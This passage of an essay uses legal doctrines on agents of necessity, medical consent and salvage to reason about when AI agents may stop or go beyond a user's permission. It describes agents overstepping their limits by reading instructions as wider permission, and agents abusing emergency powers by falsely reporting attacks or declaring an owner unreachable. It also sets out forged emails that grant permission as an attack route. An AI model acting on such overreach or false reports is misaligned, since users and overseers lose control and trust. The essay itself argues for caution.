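Even an emergency may not widen an agent's permission if the agent would have done the same thing for its own sake. In *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947), a ship carrying flour from Sydney to Singapore had reached Batavia, now Jakarta, when Singapore fell to the Japanese in February 1942. The master couldn't unload there, so he took the flour back to Australia. He didn't consult its owners because a naval officer had wrongly told him he couldn't send private messages. The shipping company charged the owners half the original freight, but the High Court of Australia,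 by four judges to one, made it return the money. The master had sailed to save the ship and everything on it as a single venture, so he hadn't made the voyage as agent for the owners of the flour.

American agency law reaches a similar result more directly, by letting circumstances alone widen an agent's authority. Under § 47 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, an agent who faces an unforeseen situation and can't practicably contact the principal may do what it reasonably believes is necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in its charge.

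The House of Lords (1989) connected the commercial cases with the medical ones in *F v West Berkshire Health Authority*. Doctors wanted to sterilise a woman of 36 who lacked the mental capacity to consent, and no English authority explained when anyone could treat such a patient. Lord Goff drew on the law on ships' masters. There must be a need to act when it is "not practicable to communicate" with the person affected, and the action must be one that a reasonable person would take in the affected person's best interests. He added that nobody may step in against the person's known wishes, or when someone more appropriate is available and willing. A surgeon treating someone who is unconscious after an accident should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient wakes up.

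Lord Goff remarked that modern communications had solved the ships' masters' original problem. Vollans, in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, argues that the main obstacle to using the doctrine today is the narrow test of what counts as necessary, rather than modern communications. He also points out that whoever deals with the agent can't tell whether the doctrine's conditions hold, a weakness that matters for AI agents. A buyer at Weymouth couldn't know whether the railway had tried to reach the tomatoes' owner, and could not safely take the railway's word for it.

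### When a refusal stops applying

Courts have been reluctant to let doctors override a recent refusal. In *Mulloy v. Hop Sang* (1935), a Canadian patient told a surgeon before an operation not to amputate his hand, and the surgeon amputated it anyway. According to PastPaperHero's *Mulloy v. Hop Sang*, the judge accepted that the amputation was medically necessary and competently done. The surgeon still lost his fee and had to pay $50 in damages.

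In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 also lets adults refuse treatment in advance, for a time when they may be unable to decide. Under section 25(4)(c), the refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which the person did not anticipate and which would have affected their decision. One such circumstance might be a new treatment with far fewer side effects. Parliament has therefore allowed a change in circumstances to lift a refusal, using a test that looks much like the one for lapsed approvals.

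*HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), decided two years before the Act, shows the kind of change that can do this. The patient, known in court as AE, was a 24-year-old woman who had been born into a Muslim family but grew up as a Jehovah's Witness with her mother. In 2001 she signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if her life was at risk. It said the refusal would stand until she revoked it in writing, which she never did. In 2003 she became gravely ill, and she was under sedation when her doctors concluded that she needed blood.

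Her father asked the High Court to let them give it. He said that she had become engaged to a Muslim man, had promised to return to Islam, and had stopped going to Jehovah's Witness meetings. Mr Justice Munby agreed. He held that the clause about written revocation had no effect, because a person can always change their mind, in writing or not. Anyone relying on an advance refusal had to prove that it was still valid, and any doubt should be resolved in favour of preserving life. AE's refusal rested entirely on her faith, so it was no longer valid once she had given that faith up.

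This is weaker support than it looks for an agent booking through Madrid now that the strike is over. AE had acted on her change of mind, and her father could point to the engagement, the promise and the missed meetings. The end of a strike is no evidence of what the user now wants. A judge also heard the evidence and decided the matter, rather than the doctors. And nobody could ask AE. Under section 25(3), an advance refusal doesn't apply while the person can still decide, because doctors must then ask them.

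AE's case was also unusual because the more dangerous mistake was to wrongly uphold the refusal, which would leave her to die. If Munby wrongly lifted it, she would live but wake up having received blood against her beliefs, which a devout Jehovah's Witness would consider a grave injury. When a user refuses an agent permission, wrongly doing nothing is seldom more dangerous than wrongly going ahead.

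Lifting a refusal also differs from gaining permission. Once AE's refusal fell away, the doctors could treat her because English law already let them act in the best interests of patients who can't decide. An agent has no such general power over its user's money. Suppose a user says, "Don't book Lisbon, I can't afford it," and receives a bonus three days later. The objection may be gone, but the agent still lacks permission to book because the user has never asked for a ticket.

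The difficult case is an exception to a wider approval, such as "Book me a flight to Lisbon, but nothing through Madrid." If the reason for the exception disappears, the rest of the instruction seems to allow the Madrid flight. The agent has new information, so it can reasonably ask once: "The strike in Madrid is over, and a flight through there is $90 cheaper. Would you like it?" Until the user says yes, it should keep looking at flights that avoid Madrid.

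### Why stopping should be easier than going further

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec rules out any action beyond an agreed scope, even one in the user's interest. Its ranking of instructions by source helps explain why. Anything in a tool's output, a quoted text or the assistant's own earlier messages has no authority unless someone higher in the ranking has delegated it. An email saying "You can now spend $800" is therefore only information, as is the agent's note to itself that the user would surely agree.

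This suggests that news from any reliable source can be a reason to stop, but only the principal can grant more permission. The organisers' announcement can end the approval for the Lisbon flight. The department's announcement of its $800 limit can't raise the user's $500 limit, although it gives the agent a good reason to ask the user about raising it.

This caution follows from the earlier rule for when to ask, which compares the chance of an objection with the harm a mistake would do. The rule would treat both directions alike if the chance and the harm were the same in each, but they usually aren't. People tend to approve things they want, so a recent approval is usually still sound, but they want very few of the countless things that nobody mentioned.

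Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 approvals, 50 of which have lapsed, and 1,000 possible additions to its tasks, 50 of which the users would welcome. It judges 90% of each group correctly. An unwanted action costs $100, and a message costs $2 of the user's time. The rates are invented to illustrate how the same accuracy can lead to very different results.

| | Approvals that may have lapsed | Additions users may want |
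|---|---|---|
| Agent is right to stop or go further | 45 | 45 |
| Agent is wrong to stop or go further | 95 | 95 |
| Cost of those 95 mistakes | $190 in needless messages | $9,500 in unwanted actions |
| Cases the agent misses | 5 lapsed approvals, costing $500 | 5 additions the user would have liked |

An agent that acts on its own judgment about additions is wrong in 95 of the 140 cases where it acts, or 68% of the time, even though its judgment is 90% accurate. If it asked about all 140 instead, the messages would cost $280, and it could still carry out the 45 additions that users wanted, with delay as the only other loss.

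Self-interest biases the agent's judgment in the same direction. DeMott quotes a comment in the Restatement of Agency on the "vulnerability" that comes from exposing a principal's property to a self-interested agent, and gives it as a reason for requiring specific consent to disloyal acts. An AI agent may have no money at stake, but developers train it to finish tasks, and reading its permission broadly often lets it do so. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had read routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given.

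A user can overrule an agent that wrongly decides to stop, but an agent that decides on its own to go beyond what the user allowed may finish before anyone knows.

Attackers also have more to gain from forging a permission than from forging bad news. A forged email saying that the conference has moved online can inconvenience the user by making an agent put off buying a ticket, while one saying that the user has approved a new payee can lead the agent to empty an account. The second forgery is much less likely to work if the system accepts bad news readily but accepts new permissions only from the principal.

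Because of this asymmetry, the agent will miss some bargains, and some users will wonder why it asked about something so obvious. A user who finds this tiresome can widen the approval, for instance by telling the agent to follow the department's limit whenever it changes. The approval then covers the $610 fare, because the user chose to tie the two limits together.

### A large loss and nobody to ask

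Asking for permission causes little delay only if someone can answer. Suppose the owner of a small online shop has an agent watch its server and has told it never to take the site offline. On Friday night she boards a ten-hour flight without internet access. An hour later, an intruder starts copying her customers' records. The agent could stop this by disconnecting the server. If it obeys her instruction, the intruder will have all the records by the time she lands.

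A human night manager would take the site offline, and most owners would be furious with one who didn't. Section 47 would probably support the manager, because the owner presumably banned taking the site offline to avoid losing sales and wasn't thinking of a burglary in progress. If an agent that understands all this must still leave the site online, the asymmetry protects the owner's instructions but sacrifices nearly everything she cares about.

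One reply is that such emergencies are rarer than they look. The owner may have a business partner, and the company that hosts the server probably has someone on duty. Lord Goff's rule against stepping in when a more appropriate person is available fits well here. The agent should call those people before it considers acting alone, and ideally the owner has told it whom to call.

The agent may also be able to protect something without going far beyond its instructions. The railway company put the horse in a stable and didn't sell it. After a ship called the *Winson* ran onto a reef in the South China Sea in 1975, salvors saved 15,429 tons of its wheat and stored it in Manila at their own expense. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *China Pacific S.A. v. Food Corporation of India (The Winson)* (1981) reports that the House of Lords made the cargo owners reimburse the salvors. Unlike selling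 the tomatoes or the furs, storage leaves the owner free to decide what to do with the goods. An agent whose job already includes managing logins could lock the account the intruder is using and leave the website running.

Sometimes neither will work, and then the best answer is a power that the owner gave before leaving. Shipping law took this approach. In *The Choko Star* (1990), a master whose ship had run aground in a river hired salvors on behalf of both the shipowners and the cargo owners. The English Court of Appeal held that he had no general authority to bind the cargo owners, so the salvors had to show necessity. The International Convention on Salvage of 1989, which came into force later, gave masters that authority in advance, so salvors no longer have to find out whether anyone could have contacted the cargo owners.

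The shop owner could write something like this:

> If someone is breaking into the server and neither I nor the hosting company answers within ten minutes, you may lock accounts, make backups or take the site offline for up to twelve hours. Don't delete anything or spend more than $200. Keep trying to reach me, and stop when I answer.

This works better for unforeseen events than an ordinary written scope because it is more specific about what the agent may do than about the emergency, so the owner doesn't need to predict how the intruder will get in. The last sentence follows Lord Goff's advice about unconscious patients by allowing the agent to do only what can't wait until the owner is available.

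She also has to decide how sure the agent must be. If ten hours offline would cost $2,000 in sales and a theft of the records would cost $50,000, disconnecting is worthwhile on average once the chance of a real attack exceeds 2,000/50,000, or 4%. But at exactly 4%, the agent would take the site down for 24 false alarms for every real attack. An owner with loyal customers might accept that more readily than one who makes most of her money in a single weekend. She should set the threshold because it is her business.

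An agent that wants to take the site down for some other reason could abuse an emergency power by calling a failed login an attack, or by sending one message to an address the owner never reads and declaring her unreachable. Ordinary software should place the calls, time the ten minutes and enforce the limits, so that the agent's own report isn't the only evidence of an emergency.

The remaining case is the owner who never wrote anything down. *Negotiorum Gestio* (2006), named after the Roman doctrine on managing an absent person's affairs, argues that English law lets people who help in such cases recover their expenses and gives them a defence if they interfere with the person or property they are protecting. They remain liable if they are negligent. That liability gives a human helper a reason to be careful, but an AI agent can't pay damages itself. A court might make the company behind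 it pay, but the agent deciding whether to step in wouldn't bear the loss.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the agent would stay within its scope here and accept the loss. A narrow exception seems better for protective steps that the owner can completely undo, that no instruction forbids, and that the agent reports immediately. Backing up the records would qualify, but taking the site offline would not, because the owner specifically ruled it out and the lost sales won't come back. She may well regret that instruction when she lands. But an agent that may override a clear "never" whenever it feels certain enough will sometimes do so when it is wrong, and she can't know in advance when that will happen.
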